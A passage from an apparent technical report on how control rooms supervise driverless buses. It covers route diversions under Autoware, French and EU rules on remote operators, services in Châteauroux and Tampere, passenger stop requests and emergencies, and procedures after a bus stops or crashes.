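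Skipping a stop can be just as simple. Suppose a bus is on its way from stop A to stop B, and the dispatcher wants it to skip stop C. The application waits until the bus reaches B and then gives it stop D as its next destination. But if the dispatcher wants it to skip B, the application has to change the destination of a bus that is already moving.

Autoware accepts such a request only while a route is set, and the attempt may fail. According to Autoware's *Mission Planner*, engineers must also have allowed route changes during automated driving, the software must class the change as safe, and the bus must be more than a set time away from the point where the route changes. If a company set that time at ten seconds, a shuttle travelling at 36 km/h would have to be more than 100 metres from the point.

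The same conditions apply to a diversion, so the operator has to check whether the bus has accepted it. If the request fails, the bus presumably keeps its old route. If the operator has already turned to another vehicle, the bus may drive up to the roadblock the diversion was meant to avoid.

Closing an area to a bus works only if the bus's software can route around the closure. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's list of remote assistance functions, which the French Ministry for Transportation reproduces, includes temporarily changing zones, for example after an emergency. But an older version of Autoware's *Mission Planner* chose a sequence of lanes on a fixed map and took no account of roadworks that blocked them. If an operator told the bus only to go to the station, it could choose the closed street again, so the operator would have to add waypoints that forced it onto another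 road.

The current version can be set to take account of lanes marked as not drivable. It is unconfirmed whether a control room can mark lanes this way while buses are in service.

Entering diversions one at a time would also be slow. At 30 seconds per bus, a single operator would need ten minutes to divert 20 buses, and the last bus could travel six kilometres in that time at 36 km/h. A fleet system therefore needs a single command that covers every bus. Buses already inside the area need a way out before the closure can apply to them.

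Autoware also does not let an operator delete a route while the bus is driving on it. To end a run, the operator can either let the bus finish its current leg without sending another, or give it a nearer destination. To stop the bus sooner, the operator has to order a minimal risk manoeuvre.

After its last stop, a bus cannot always drive itself back to the depot, because the depot may lie outside the roads where the system is allowed to drive. Someone then has to drive the bus manually. EU rules let a person standing nearby do this with the handheld control described earlier, both from the depot to the first stop and from the last stop back to the depot.

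### Roads the bus may use

When a street is closed, a driverless bus can use only other roads within its operating domain, while a human driver can take any street that is wide enough. The French Ministry for Transportation allows an operator to order a turn only if it keeps the bus within that domain. EU rules require a bus to stop when it reaches the edge of its domain, so if an operator picks a street outside it, the bus should stop instead of taking the diversion.

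The map offers some protection, because Autoware can only plan routes along lanes that are on it. But a road can be on the map without being approved. In Châteauroux, a town in central France where the transport company Keolis runs two automated shuttles, the passenger route is 5 kilometres long, while the project has mapped 45 kilometres of road. AtmoGreen Studio's *Châteauroux* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade outlet Bevolt, says the larger map is meant for adapting routes if necessary. Whether the shuttles may carry passengers on all 45 kilometres is unconfirmed. A control room needs to show approved roads separately from those that are only mapped, or an operator in a hurry may choose an unapproved one.

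### Safety intervention or service decision

In France, a licensed operator may be needed to press a button at one moment but not at another. Under the French Ministry for Transportation's guidance described earlier, this depends on the reason for the change and the time available. A late change of route or stops in response to a hazard counts as remote intervention. Decisions made before the bus sets out, such as the day's timetable, do not, and neither do late changes unrelated to a hazard or to the working of the automated system.

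During a ten-second warning, a vehicle travels 83 metres at 30 km/h or 139 metres at 50 km/h. During a twenty-second warning, it travels 167 or 278 metres at the same speeds, respectively.

Suppose there is a fire just beyond a junction, and the operator wants the bus to turn off before reaching it. This meets both criteria for an intervention, because a hazard prompted it and it has to happen within seconds, but it may fail. Assume that the operator is already watching, takes one second to decide and five to enter the new route, and that the bus has to brake at 1 m/s² to 15 km/h to take the corner.

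| | At 30 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the junction with ten seconds' notice | 83 m | 139 m |
| Distance covered while the operator acts | 50 m | 83 m |
| Distance left | 33 m | 56 m |
| Distance needed to slow for the corner | 26 m | 88 m |

At 30 km/h the bus can just make the turn, but at 50 km/h it cannot, and the operator would do better to order a stop. If the software also required ten seconds between receiving a new route and reaching the junction, it would reject the turn at either speed. The operator would then have to start 16 seconds before the junction, when the bus is 133 metres away at 30 km/h or 222 metres away at 50 km/h. An operator who has not been watching has even less chance of ordering the turn in time, because drivers needed 20 seconds or more to understand an unfamiliar scene.

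A dispatcher who skips a stop because nobody on board wants to get off and nobody is waiting is making a service decision. A mistake would leave someone standing at the stop but would not create a driving hazard. Skipping the same stop at the last moment because a wall beside it is about to collapse is an intervention, even if the command to the bus is the same.

The two tests conflict when a hazard leaves plenty of time, as in the earlier example of a fire two kilometres up the road. In the summary of its guidance, the ministry mentions only the cause, and assigns route changes due to traffic hazards or system failures to the licensed operator however much time there is. A company would be safer following the summary, because at worst a licensed operator would handle a change that a dispatcher could have made. The opposite mistake would put an unlicensed person in a role that the law reserves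 for licensed operators.

The test is lenient for on-demand services, whose routes can change many times a day as new bookings arrive. A detour to collect another passenger is a service decision, so booking software could presumably order it without a licensed operator's approval. The Paris region's transport authority plans to start an on-demand service with automated minibuses in early 2028, according to Le Journal de l'Automobile's *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome* (2026).

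### Sharing a line with ordinary buses in Châteauroux

Dispatchers on a town's bus network already hold buses for connections, fill gaps in the timetable and arrange diversions. When driverless shuttles join the network, the company has to decide which of these jobs the dispatchers keep.

Barbier described Keolis's 2024 plans for Châteauroux, in which the company would add fleet functions for driverless vehicles to the software that the network already used to manage its buses and inform passengers. She divided the work into dispatch and fleet management, supervision and remote assistance, and passenger support, with technical help available to all three. Keolis ruled out remote driving for cybersecurity reasons. It wanted to use its experience of control centres for automated metros to avoid overloading staff.

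Shared software would help when, for example, a burst water main closes a street. The dispatcher tells the drivers of the ordinary buses, who find their own way around. The shuttles need a new route on approved roads, and on the ministry's cautious reading, a licensed remote operator has to send it. If the dispatcher and the remote operator work in the same system, the dispatcher can see which stops the shuttles will miss, and the displays there can stop announcing the shuttles.

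Sharing control between a dispatcher and a remote operator can also cause new mistakes, because both can give instructions to the same vehicle. For example, the dispatcher may be holding a shuttle at the station for a late train when the remote operator wants it to leave because of smoke nearby. The software needs a fixed order of priority in which safety instructions come first. Otherwise, the shuttle may wait for the train while each person thinks the other has dealt with the problem.

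The software cannot detect why someone has pressed a button, so it cannot apply the ministry's test by itself. One practical option would be to divide the work according to the timings in Autoware. Dispatchers could hold shuttles and drop later stops for service reasons, since both changes take effect only when the shuttle is stationary. Remote operators would send every change of route to a moving shuttle, whatever the reason. This would give them a few purely commercial changes to handle, such as dropping the next stop because it is empty, but nobody would have to settle a legal question in ten seconds.

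It is unconfirmed whether Keolis has put its shared software into use, and the project has changed considerably since the partners were announced. According to electrive's *Mach2 consortium will unleash driverless shuttles in France* (2023), EasyMile was to provide the driving system, and the technology services company Equans the system for dispatching and locating vehicles. In *A first in public transport* (2023), Equans promised a service without a supervisor on board in 2026. Keolis' *No operator autonomous driving on the right track at SEMA* describes a trial of EasyMile shuttles at a shooting centre near the town, where they carried spectators and athletes between the car park and the ranges, monitored from an on-site control centre.

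By March 2026, the Chinese company WeRide supplied the driving system. The Connexion's *Self-driving buses to arrive in France in next six months* (2026) reported plans for a 2.5-kilometre route from September, on which one supervisor would coordinate several shuttles. Motorionline's *Renault Mach2* (2026) reports that the service opened on 2 December instead, on a route twice as long between the railway station and a swimming centre. Two shuttles run six days a week from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. at up to 36 km/h, and Keolis's local subsidiary runs the control centre. Neither EasyMile nor Equans is among the four partners Motorionline names, so the dispatch system may have changed along with the driving software.

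*Les navettes autonomes font leur entrée à Châteauroux* (Hamon, 2026) also reports that the shuttles still carry a safety driver who can take over if necessary, and that driverless operation under remote supervision is still only the project's goal. For now, the safety driver can correct a diversion that the control room sends too late. Removing the safety driver will become harder if the next generation of shuttles, due in 2027, reaches its planned top speed of 70 km/h. To give ten seconds' notice at that speed, the control room will have to send a diversion when the shuttle is 194 metres away, compared with 100 metres today.

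## Talking to passengers and helping them from a distance

When the safety driver leaves, passengers lose the only member of staff they can see. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports interviews with all six safety operators on the MultiCAV services in Oxfordshire, which ran an automated minibus in 2023. The operators kept every normal duty of a British bus driver, including helping passengers with accessibility needs. For most of the trial, a second driver rode along to help the first and talk to passengers. The services had no safety incidents or near misses, but with so many staff on board, they are better evidence of what drivers do than of how passengers manage alone.

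When they had passengers, the drivers also often took over just before places where they expected the software to brake harshly or swerve. One regularly did so near the entrance to an old power station. A remote operator cannot take over the brakes in this way. The control room could cap the speed before such places, but correcting the software is better.

### Which duties a control room can take over

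In Japan, Hashimoto, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation and Analysis of Necessary Tasks and Responses for Unmanned Automated Bus*, went through a bus driver's tasks with drivers and a bus company and discussed who or what would do each one on a bus without crew. They had already observed drivers at work and drawn bowtie diagrams, which place a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

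The table follows their division of duties among equipment, the remote operator and staff on site. The rows on disputes and illness extend it to situations any bus driver may face.

| Duty | Equipment | Control room | Person on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Automatic announcements | Answers individual questions | Rarely necessary |
| Collecting fares | Ticket machine or gate | Arranges later payment if a passenger cannot pay | Repairs a broken fare box |
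| Watching the doors | May detect a trapped passenger | Checks the cameras and opens the doors | Repairs a failed door |
| Noticing people at the stop | Reliability still uncertain | Sees only what the cameras cover | Could notice a late runner |
| Helping wheelchair users and blind passengers | Ramp, if the bus has one | Gives spoken directions | Helps people on and off |
| Calming disputes | Stop button and call point | Speaks to those involved and calls the police | Separates people |
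| Helping in illness or injury | Call point | Calls an ambulance and instructs other passengers | Gives first aid |
| Evacuating the bus | Powered doors | Opens the doors and gives instructions | Leads people to safety |

Hashimoto and colleagues were confident about relatively few of these tasks, including automatic announcements and settling fares. If a passenger's card has too little credit, the remote operator can agree to let them pay the difference next time. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator would reassure the passengers until staff arrived to guide them away from the bus.

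A window broken by a flying stone is harder to handle, because the software may not detect it. Under the Japanese plan, a passenger would press the emergency stop button or tell the operator, and the company would then send someone. Passengers thus take over part of the driver's job of noticing problems, which works only if they know what to report and how.

Before leaving a stop, a driver takes a few seconds to check that no one is caught in the door, that passengers have sat down or taken hold of a rail, and that no cyclist is passing while someone gets off. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted manufacturers to confirm whether equipment could make these checks automatically. They left open how the bus should respond to someone who asks to get on or off after the doors have closed. One possibility is to reopen the doors if a passenger presses the stop button before the bus sets off.

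The answer affects how many operators a fleet needs. Suppose each of 20 town buses leaves a stop 30 times an hour, and an operator spends ten seconds checking each departure. That takes

20 × 30 × 10 = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes of work every hour.

In the earlier queueing example, requests for help took only 30 minutes of operator time an hour. If operators also have to check the doors, the fleet needs at least three of them, even with no waiting time and no breaks.

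### Tampere line 301

Line 301 in Tampere avoids much of this work because it has only two stops, one in the Lintuhytti housing area and the other at the Hervantajärvi tram stop. The route is 1.2 kilometres long, according to CIVITAS's *Tampere advances remote-controlled autonomous mobility through metaCCAZE*. The journey takes about eight minutes, so the bus averages only 9 km/h, although it may travel at 25 km/h.

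When the service started in November 2025, its timetable had two trips an hour in each direction, from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. at weekends, according to Tampere University's *Schedule and Route Information* (2025). With four departures an hour, ten-second door checks would take an operator 40 seconds an hour.

The local transport authority had hoped to remove the safety driver long before 24 June 2026. Nysse's *Lintuhytti*, which describes an earlier free trial on the line, gave 2024 as the year the safety driver would leave. While there was still a safety driver, the bus sometimes prompted them to authorise a route round an obstacle. The control room presumably authorises these routes now.

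Staff watch every trip in real time. The audio and video link to the cabin is always open, so a passenger can reach them by speaking clearly. This also lets staff overhear conversations that have nothing to do with the bus. Passengers also have an emergency phone and an emergency button that stops the bus quickly.

All 12 passengers must sit and wear a seat belt, so the bus can brake much harder than it could with people standing. From 25 km/h, it would take 24 metres to stop with the gentle braking in the earlier delivery van example. At 5 m/s², it would stop in about five metres, but braking that hard could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

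Nysse says the bus doesn't leave until everyone has paid and fastened their seat belt. It is unconfirmed whether sensors or staff check this. A passenger who refuses to pay or buckle up could hold up the bus, and the control room can only try to persuade them or send someone. Dawn.fi's *Kuski lähti, etävalvonta tuli* reports that inspectors also make random ticket checks.

Nysse warns that the control room has only a limited view of the area around the stops and may not notice someone running for the bus in time, so it advises passengers to come early. Anyone who misses a bus on this timetable waits half an hour for the next one.

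Heating the cabin in winter also drains the battery. An ordinary minibus takes over during charging breaks and disruptions, so Tampere still needs drivers for the line. Passenger numbers and incident figures for the months without a safety driver are unconfirmed, so there is no public measure of how often people called the control room or what they needed.

### Call points and doors

The EU requires much of the equipment found on line 301 for services that rely on a remote operator: cameras inside and out, an audiovisual call point and doors that the operator can open. The call point must also have unambiguous signs, and the automated driving system must report major faults to the people on board.

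These requirements depend on one another. If a passenger reports smoke, the operator needs the cabin camera to see where it is, the outside cameras to check that nobody will step into traffic, and the door control to let people out. If parked cars hide an approaching cyclist from the cameras, the operator has to choose between risking a collision and keeping people in the smoke. It would then be reasonable to open the doors and tell passengers to look out for traffic.

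Call points may not work for people who do not communicate by speech. On line 301, both the open microphone and the emergency phone rely on speech. A deaf passenger can press the stop button or try to attract attention on camera. A text screen would also let them explain the problem. Someone who feels threatened by another passenger may be afraid to speak aloud, and none of the channels Nysse describes lets a passenger send a discreet message.

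In France, someone other than the licensed operator may talk to passengers. A service agent can therefore stay on the line with a frightened passenger while the operator deals with the vehicle, as long as the agent tells the operator anything that affects where or whether the vehicle should stop.

### The passenger stop request

Passengers can directly order only one action, a stop for safety, by making a "passenger stop request", according to the French Ministry for Transportation. The ministry's 2024 guidance describes the rules for these requests in a draft decree on urban shuttles. It is unconfirmed whether the final decree kept those rules.

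A passenger makes the request with a push-button or a dedicated handle. The control room receives an alarm that identifies the vehicle and stays active until the operator acknowledges it. What happens next depends on where the bus is:

- If it is at a station or just leaving one, it stops immediately.
- If it is elsewhere, it stops as soon as it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and at most 30 seconds after the request. The operator can prevent this stop by acknowledging the request first.

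The immediate stop at a station applies when a passenger is most likely to have an arm or a coat caught in the door. If the vehicle stopped even one second later, it could drag them several metres. The ministry describes no way for the operator to cancel that stop.

Between stations, the bus may need time to reach a safe place to stop. In 30 seconds, it could travel 208 metres at 25 km/h or 417 metres at 50 km/h, which may be enough to clear a junction or leave a short tunnel. The bus stops even if nobody in the control room responds.

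The operator may have very little time to cancel a stop. A bus travelling at 25 km/h that starts braking gently at once comes to a standstill after seven seconds. In the DLR simulation, participants took six to eight seconds just to accept a request. An operator could therefore mostly cancel only stops that the bus had postponed, for example because it was crossing a junction.

The word "acknowledge" could dangerously mislead operators. In many alarm systems, acknowledging an alarm only means that someone has seen it, but in the French draft it also prevents the stop. An operator who presses the button to silence the alarm before checking the cabin could keep the bus moving with someone trapped or under attack inside. The control desk should have separate buttons for "seen" and "continue driving", and the second should work only after the operator has opened the cabin picture.

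Even a careful operator can cancel a genuine alarm. If the camera shows passengers sitting quietly, the operator may conclude that a child pressed the button, when a passenger has chest pain or has smelled burning plastic. The bus then drives on, and the person who raised the alarm may believe that help is on its way. The ministry's account includes no rule for a second request. A sensible rule would prevent the operator from cancelling a second request.

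A rough calculation suggests that operators should rarely cancel passengers' stop requests. Suppose a fleet of 20 buses gets ten requests a day, one of them genuine. An operator who tries to filter them and wrongly cancels 5% of the genuine ones would miss one every 20 days on average. If every request stopped the bus instead, the nine false alarms would each cause a delay of perhaps three minutes. That adds up to 27 minutes a day, which is small for a fleet in service for 320 bus-hours a day.

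These figures are invented, and they leave out the danger of stopping in a bad place, which is the best reason to cancel a stop request. If a passenger feels sick in a tunnel, the operator can tell them that the bus will stop outside, where an ambulance can reach it. The operator should then order a stop at a specific place, because cancelling the request does not arrange a later stop.

### From a collapse to the ambulance

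A medical emergency shows what a control room can and cannot do with a voice link. In this example, a man and a woman are the only passengers on a bus travelling at 25 km/h when the man slumps in his seat. The times below assume that the woman reacts quickly, an operator is free and the ambulance takes eight minutes to arrive.

| Time after the collapse | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The woman presses the stop button |
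| 17 seconds | The bus comes to a halt |
| 18 seconds | The operator opens the cabin picture and speaks to her |
| 40 seconds | She reports that he is not responding or breathing normally |
| 1 minute | The emergency service answers, and the operator gives the bus's exact position |
| 1 minute 15 seconds | The operator checks the outside cameras and opens the doors |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | The woman starts chest compressions under instruction |
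| 9 minutes | The ambulance arrives |

Control-room operators can give some kinds of help in an emergency as well as a driver could. They can see on a map where the bus is, which a passenger may not know, and can send field staff during the call. If they work in another region, they need a number that reaches the emergency centre for the bus's location. They should also connect the emergency dispatcher directly to the cabin if they can, because relaying medical instructions takes longer and may introduce mistakes.

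The operator must decide whether to stop the bus at once or let it continue to the tram stop. Stopping is better unless an ambulance cannot reach the place. Even on a route as short as line 301, the last 600 metres would take four minutes at an average of 9 km/h, and the woman would be trying to give first aid in a moving vehicle. Once the bus has stopped, the operator has to make sure that it doesn't set off again while people are working inside.

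Without the woman, the operator has nobody to instruct, so the man receives no first aid for nine minutes unless someone from the street comes in through the open doors. A driver who noticed the collapse could start chest compressions within a minute.

An unconscious passenger may get no help if nobody notices him. He cannot press a button, and slumped in a seat he looks much like a man asleep. On line 301, staff watch continuously and the longest ride is about eight minutes. In a service where operators wait for alerts, he could travel unnoticed to the end of the route and back.

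Automatic detection could help, although Hashimoto and colleagues had yet to establish to what extent equipment could monitor passengers' movements. More simply, an operator can look into the cabin at every terminus and speak to anyone still on board. If there is no reply, the bus stays there and the operator calls for help.

A queue in the control room would also lengthen these times. In the earlier example, with one operator for 20 buses, the mean wait was three minutes. Emergency calls therefore have to go to the front of the queue, and another member of staff must be able to take an emergency call if the operator is already handling one.

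### Passengers who need physical help

Hashimoto and colleagues write that helping wheelchair users, people with prams and visually impaired passengers get on and off the bus "requires human assistance". They considered this hard to provide without crew on board and left it for further study.

An automatic ramp would help wheelchair users board, but the bus would also have to stop close enough to the kerb for the ramp to reach it. Four of the six safety operators on the first MultiCAV service said that the bus stopped too far out, although this later improved. Once on board, the passenger may need someone to secure the wheelchair, which a remote operator cannot do even if the camera shows that a strap is loose.

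Spoken directions to the door and a free seat may be enough for a blind passenger if the operator can see both the person and the way in. On line 301, the operator may not be able to see both because the view around the stops is limited.

The Tampere bus has room for prams but is not accessible to wheelchair users. It has no ramp, and Nysse says there is too little space to carry a wheelchair safely. The November 2025 information sheet allowed standard wheelchairs and excluded only electric ones, because of weight limits. Nysse published the stricter rule while the safety driver was still on board and attributes it to the design of current vehicles, so removing the driver doesn't explain the change. Without a driver, though, exceptions are harder to make, since nobody is there to lift a folding wheelchair through the door.

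The rules for small shuttles can also differ from those for ordinary buses. In 2019, France adopted an order for automated shuttles carrying nine to sixteen people. The order follows the UN rules for buses with several exceptions, including the minimum number of seats and the width of the service door, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *French legislation on the definition of "urban shuttles" (French language only)* (2019). A manufacturer may need such exceptions to build a small vehicle, but a narrow door is a serious problem for wheelchair users.

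Nysse responds to the problem by saying that robot buses are still in development. This is a fair defence of an experiment, but a weaker one for a service that is already part of the regular network and charges the normal fare. A transport authority could offer an accessible vehicle on request, but wheelchair users would be treated worse if they had to book while everyone else could just turn up. It is unconfirmed whether the minibus that replaces the robot bus during charging breaks can carry wheelchair users.

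The other solution is to keep someone on board, as planned in Stavanger. That person could lower a ramp, fasten a strap or give first aid, though this would mean paying another wage.

### Feeling safe without staff

Research from Estonia suggests people become more willing to use driverless buses after a trial in their area. Krister Kalda of Tallinn University of Technology and his team surveyed 1,000 residents of Rae, a municipality outside Tallinn, before and after a pilot with an on-demand minibus. The share who said they would use automated buses daily rose from 43% to 86%, according to ERR News' *Driverless buses feel safer after passengers try them, Estonian thesis finds*. The share who flatly refused fell from 17.1% to 6.7%.

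The increase is large, but the Estonian pilots had safety operators, so it is weak evidence of how people feel when no staff are present. Kalda sometimes did the job himself. Some parents in Rae regularly booked the bus for trips to kindergarten, but they might have felt differently if the only staff had been on a screen.

Passengers also disagreed about whether they wanted an attendant on board. Kalda found that Estonians generally preferred no supervisor in the vehicle, while older people and those with a Russian background definitely wanted an attendant. A service without one could therefore suit the average passenger but put off many of the older people who depend on buses most.

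Passengers may stop fearing the driving after a few smooth rides. In Oxfordshire, an electronic sign showed passengers when the bus was driving itself, and the safety operators liked it. But passengers may also fear each other, and neither smooth rides nor a sign helps someone who is alone with an aggressive stranger at half past ten at night.

The MultiCAV drivers knew that problem from their normal work, and some mentioned fights between passengers on London buses. The passengers on the trial were friendly and curious, so the trial did not test how to handle a dispute.

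An operator who sees a fight can speak through the loudspeaker and call the police. Stopping the bus is a harder decision, because it keeps the victim inside with the attacker if the doors stay shut and may leave both of them on an empty road if the doors open. If no one is in immediate danger of injury, it may be safer to continue to a busy, well-lit stop and have the police meet the bus there. If someone is already being hurt, the operator should stop and open the doors at once so that the victim can escape.

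The drivers' enthusiasm for the trial is also a poor guide to how bus crews in general would react to a control room. Flower and colleagues report that the company looked for people who were positive about the trial, and the six drivers kept their jobs throughout. Drivers who expect a remote operator to replace them have more to lose, as do passengers who rely on those drivers to lower the ramp.

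## When the vehicle has stopped or its automation has failed

A driverless bus that halts between stops with its hazard lights on may be blocked by a van, or it may have had a sensor fail, run into fog or hit someone. The operator has to find out why it stopped before deciding whether it should move again, because in some of these cases a restart could injure someone.

### From the alert to the report

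EU and German rules specify parts of the procedure, such as whom the vehicle must warn and what it must record, but not the full sequence of steps for the control room. It makes sense to deal with people before faults. Suppose an eight-metre bus with six passengers stops just beyond a junction.

1. **Alert.** The bus reports that it has started a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the cause is a major failure, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the system to signal it immediately to the people on board, the operator and other road users. One operator takes charge of the bus.
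2. **Check of passengers and surroundings.** The operator looks into the cabin, speaks to the passengers and checks the outside cameras for injured people, smoke and approaching traffic.
3. **Diagnosis.** The operator compares the vehicle's message with the pictures. If the message reports an obstacle and the road looks empty, the obstacle may have gone, the sensor may be dirty or the camera may not show the right place.
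4. **Decision.** The operator restarts the bus, waits, sends staff or orders a tow.
5. **Report.** The operator writes down what happened and why they chose as they did.

Before anyone gets off, the operator should deactivate the automated driving system. Under EU rules, successful self-checks can be enough for a bus to set off again without human approval. A bus that did this while a passenger was stepping down could injure them.

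Restarting is right when the cause of the stop has gone and the bus is fit to drive. Waiting is right when the cause will end without help, such as a heavy shower or a passing procession, provided the operator sets a time limit and tells the passengers how long it is. Staff have to go out when the problem has to be fixed by hand, for example by wiping a lens or dragging a fallen branch off the road. If the brakes, steering or power supply have failed, the bus will usually need a tow.

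How long passengers wait depends partly on when the operator calls field staff. If staff are 15 minutes away and the operator first spends ten minutes on restarts that fail, the passengers wait 25 minutes. If the operator calls immediately, staff may make an unnecessary trip because a restart fixes the problem. A reasonable compromise is to try one restart before calling, but to send staff at once if the bus is standing somewhere dangerous.

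The report takes its times from the vehicle's records, which show when the manoeuvre began, when the bus stopped and which failures it detected, each with a position and a time accurate to one second. Investigators must be able to retrieve this data even if the main power supply is dead. The operator has to add what the vehicle cannot record, such as whom they telephoned and why they judged that the bus could safely continue.

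### What has gone wrong

The French Ministry for Transportation divides the causes of remote intervention into outside hazards, technical failures, problems with passengers and "functional insufficiency", which means that nothing is broken but the software is not good enough for the situation. A slightly different division is more practical for an operator with a stopped bus.

| Cause | What reaches the control room | What the operator can do | What remains out of reach |
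|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | A request, with pictures | Identify it, approve a way round, change the route or send staff | Removing it |
| Condition outside the operating domain | A warning as the bus stops | Wait, inform passengers, arrange a replacement | Extending the domain |
| Failed component | A fault message | Restart the system or request a slow move to a better place | Repairing it |
| Misjudgement the software has not detected | Nothing | Order a stop, if they notice in time | Preventing a sudden collision |

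The best evidence on the variety of obstacles comes from people who manage ordinary traffic. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 staff at Birmingham's National Exhibition Centre, where a project planned to run a shuttle to a nearby business park. The group included bus drivers, traffic safety staff, event managers and marshals, all with at least three years' experience. In two sessions of about an hour, they described situations that could trouble the shuttle and stuck notes on a map of its route.

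This produced 105 scenarios, including a stag jumping over the fence and dashing into the road, an unattended horse, rolls of carpet in the carriageway, strong wind dragging a barrier along the street, and a forklift truck on the wrong side of the road.

An operator could help with only some of these cases. They could approve a path round the carpet or send someone to remove it, and they could tell the bus to wait until someone catches the horse. The software has to handle the stag and the forklift, because both require a reaction within a second or two.

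Medojevic and colleagues sorted the scenarios by whether the difficulty lay in perceiving something, manoeuvring or making a decision. Only 18 involved a single kind of difficulty, while 59 combined two and 28 combined all three. Training control-room staff on one kind of difficulty at a time would therefore leave out most of the scenarios.

The staff drew these scenarios from their experience, not from incidents involving the shuttle. The researchers had also given them a presentation on the weaknesses of automated vehicles, which may have influenced the scenarios they thought of. The list shows what a shuttle could encounter on this site, but not how often.

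Some of the scenarios came from the centre's traffic control. During large events, the centre reverses the flow on some roads, closes others and sends queues through the car parks. It may suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the neighbouring airport. The researchers found no direct link between the centre's traffic control and the vehicles, so the bus or its operator would have to interpret temporary signs and marshals' directions. All seven scenarios that involved only a decision were of this type. They are the easiest for a control room to prevent, because a telephone call before the change would let the operator reroute the shuttle or end its run.

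The operator can do less in bad weather. The system must stop at set limits, which can include rain, snow, fog, poor light and worn lane markings, and the operator has no authority to extend them, even if the fog looks thin enough to drive in.

They can, however, act before the weather arrives. A band of rain 20 kilometres away and moving towards the route at 40 km/h will take half an hour to reach it, which gives every bus on a 15-minute loop time to finish its trip and wait at a terminus. Without a warning, the buses may all stop wherever they are when the rain starts. *When Stopping Fails*, by Tandon and colleagues, describes a storm in Austin in which several driverless cars pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

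When a component fails, the response depends on how much the bus can still do. If the fault does not significantly affect the bus's performance, EU rules require only a safe response, which may allow the bus to continue. If the automated system can no longer drive, the bus has to stop. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the stopping manoeuvre has to take account of what still works.

A restart may clear a software fault, but it can also hide a mechanical one. A loose plug on a lidar might interrupt the signal once an hour but work during every self-check. An operator who restarts the bus each time would keep sending it back into traffic with the same defect. The company can prevent this by setting a limit, such as withdrawing a bus after its second identical failure in a day. The limit only works if the operator who handles the second failure can see the report of the first.

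### Mistakes that produce no request

The most difficult failure for a control room occurs when the software misreads a scene without registering any uncertainty. The vehicle then sends no request or fault message, so the operator has to notice the mistake unaided, possibly while dealing with another vehicle.

Two incidents in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 may be examples. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that one Waymo car drove through an exploding firework with a passenger on board, and an empty one caught fire after driving over a firework. It is unconfirmed whether either car had sent a request for help. At a California hearing in 2024, cited by Tandon and colleagues, a speaker described driverless cars that "drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires".

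A rough calculation shows why occasional glances at the screens are a weak defence. Suppose an operator looks at each of 20 buses in turn for five seconds, so that each bus comes round every 100 seconds. The probability that an error of D seconds overlaps with a glance is

P = (D + 5) / 100, up to a maximum of 1.

An error that lasts ten seconds has a 15% chance of coinciding with one of the operator's glances at the bus. Even then, the operator may see only the last moment of it and still has to understand what is happening. A bus at 25 km/h travels about 660 metres in the 95 seconds between glances. An error that lasts at least that long will always coincide with a glance, so operators who watch this way mainly find buses that are stuck.

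The participants in Coventry relied heavily on the vehicles' own reports, so the chance of noticing would probably be lower in practice. In the Birmingham list, 92 of the 105 scenarios involved perception. In each of these, the software might detect the problem and stop, or it might fail to detect it and drive on without alerting anyone.

Undetected mistakes can also leave a vehicle stationary. On the same evening in July, a disabled Waymo car stopped near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. According to SFist, other Waymo cars lined up behind it instead of driving round it, and human drivers were slow to realise that they had to pass the whole row. The cars behind may have classified the disabled car as part of an ordinary traffic queue, which would not have triggered a request for help.

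Fleet software can find such cases without interpreting the scene or relying on the bus to detect its own mistake. It could alert the operator whenever a bus has stood still for more than a minute away from a stop, or when a bus takes twice as long as usual to cover a section of its route. Ordinary traffic jams would also trigger these alerts and take up some of the operator's time.

Under the French ministry's scheme, passengers may also report outside hazards and problems on board, but the scheme does not list them as a source of reports about failures or weaknesses of the system itself. Yet they are better placed than the operator to notice that their bus is heading into a flooded underpass. Companies should tell passengers that they may press the stop button in such cases too.

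### When the bus may move again

After an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre, the EU condition described earlier requires self-checks, the operator or both to confirm that the cause is gone. After a crash, the system must aim to stop the vehicle and reach a minimal risk condition. It may resume normal operation only when self-checks, the operator or both have confirmed that the vehicle is safe to operate. The European Commission's 2026 amendment did not change these conditions.

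Because the text uses "or/and", a manufacturer can design a bus that restarts after a crash without a human decision. This is reasonable if a shopping trolley has bumped into the bus and all the sensors still work. It is dangerous if the bus has hit a person, because self-checks test for vehicle faults and the bus could pass them with the person lying underneath.

The best-known example is the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, mentioned earlier. A human driver struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about six metres. Staying stopped would have spared her the injuries from being dragged, although Tandon and colleagues present the crash as a case in which a sudden stop made matters worse.

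California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company halted its driverless service across the United States. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. It had not fully disclosed the dragging at first, and in 2024 the federal road safety agency fined it for incomplete crash reports.

The EU's conditions, which predate the crash, might not have prevented the dragging. They forbid a return to normal operation after a crash, but pulling over can itself be a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the same rule requires the system to attempt. A transport company could close this gap with a stricter rule that keeps the bus where it is after any contact with a person until somebody at the scene has looked underneath. This would also rule out the slow clearing move that an operator can request. The bus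 might block a lane for 15 minutes, but that is much less serious than dragging someone.

If the software can no longer drive, a member of staff can move the bus with the hand-held control described earlier, keeping it in direct sight and standing no more than ten metres away. The regulation limits the bus to 6 km/h during this. If the person takes one second to react and the bus then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops within about two metres. At 25 km/h, it would need 13 metres.

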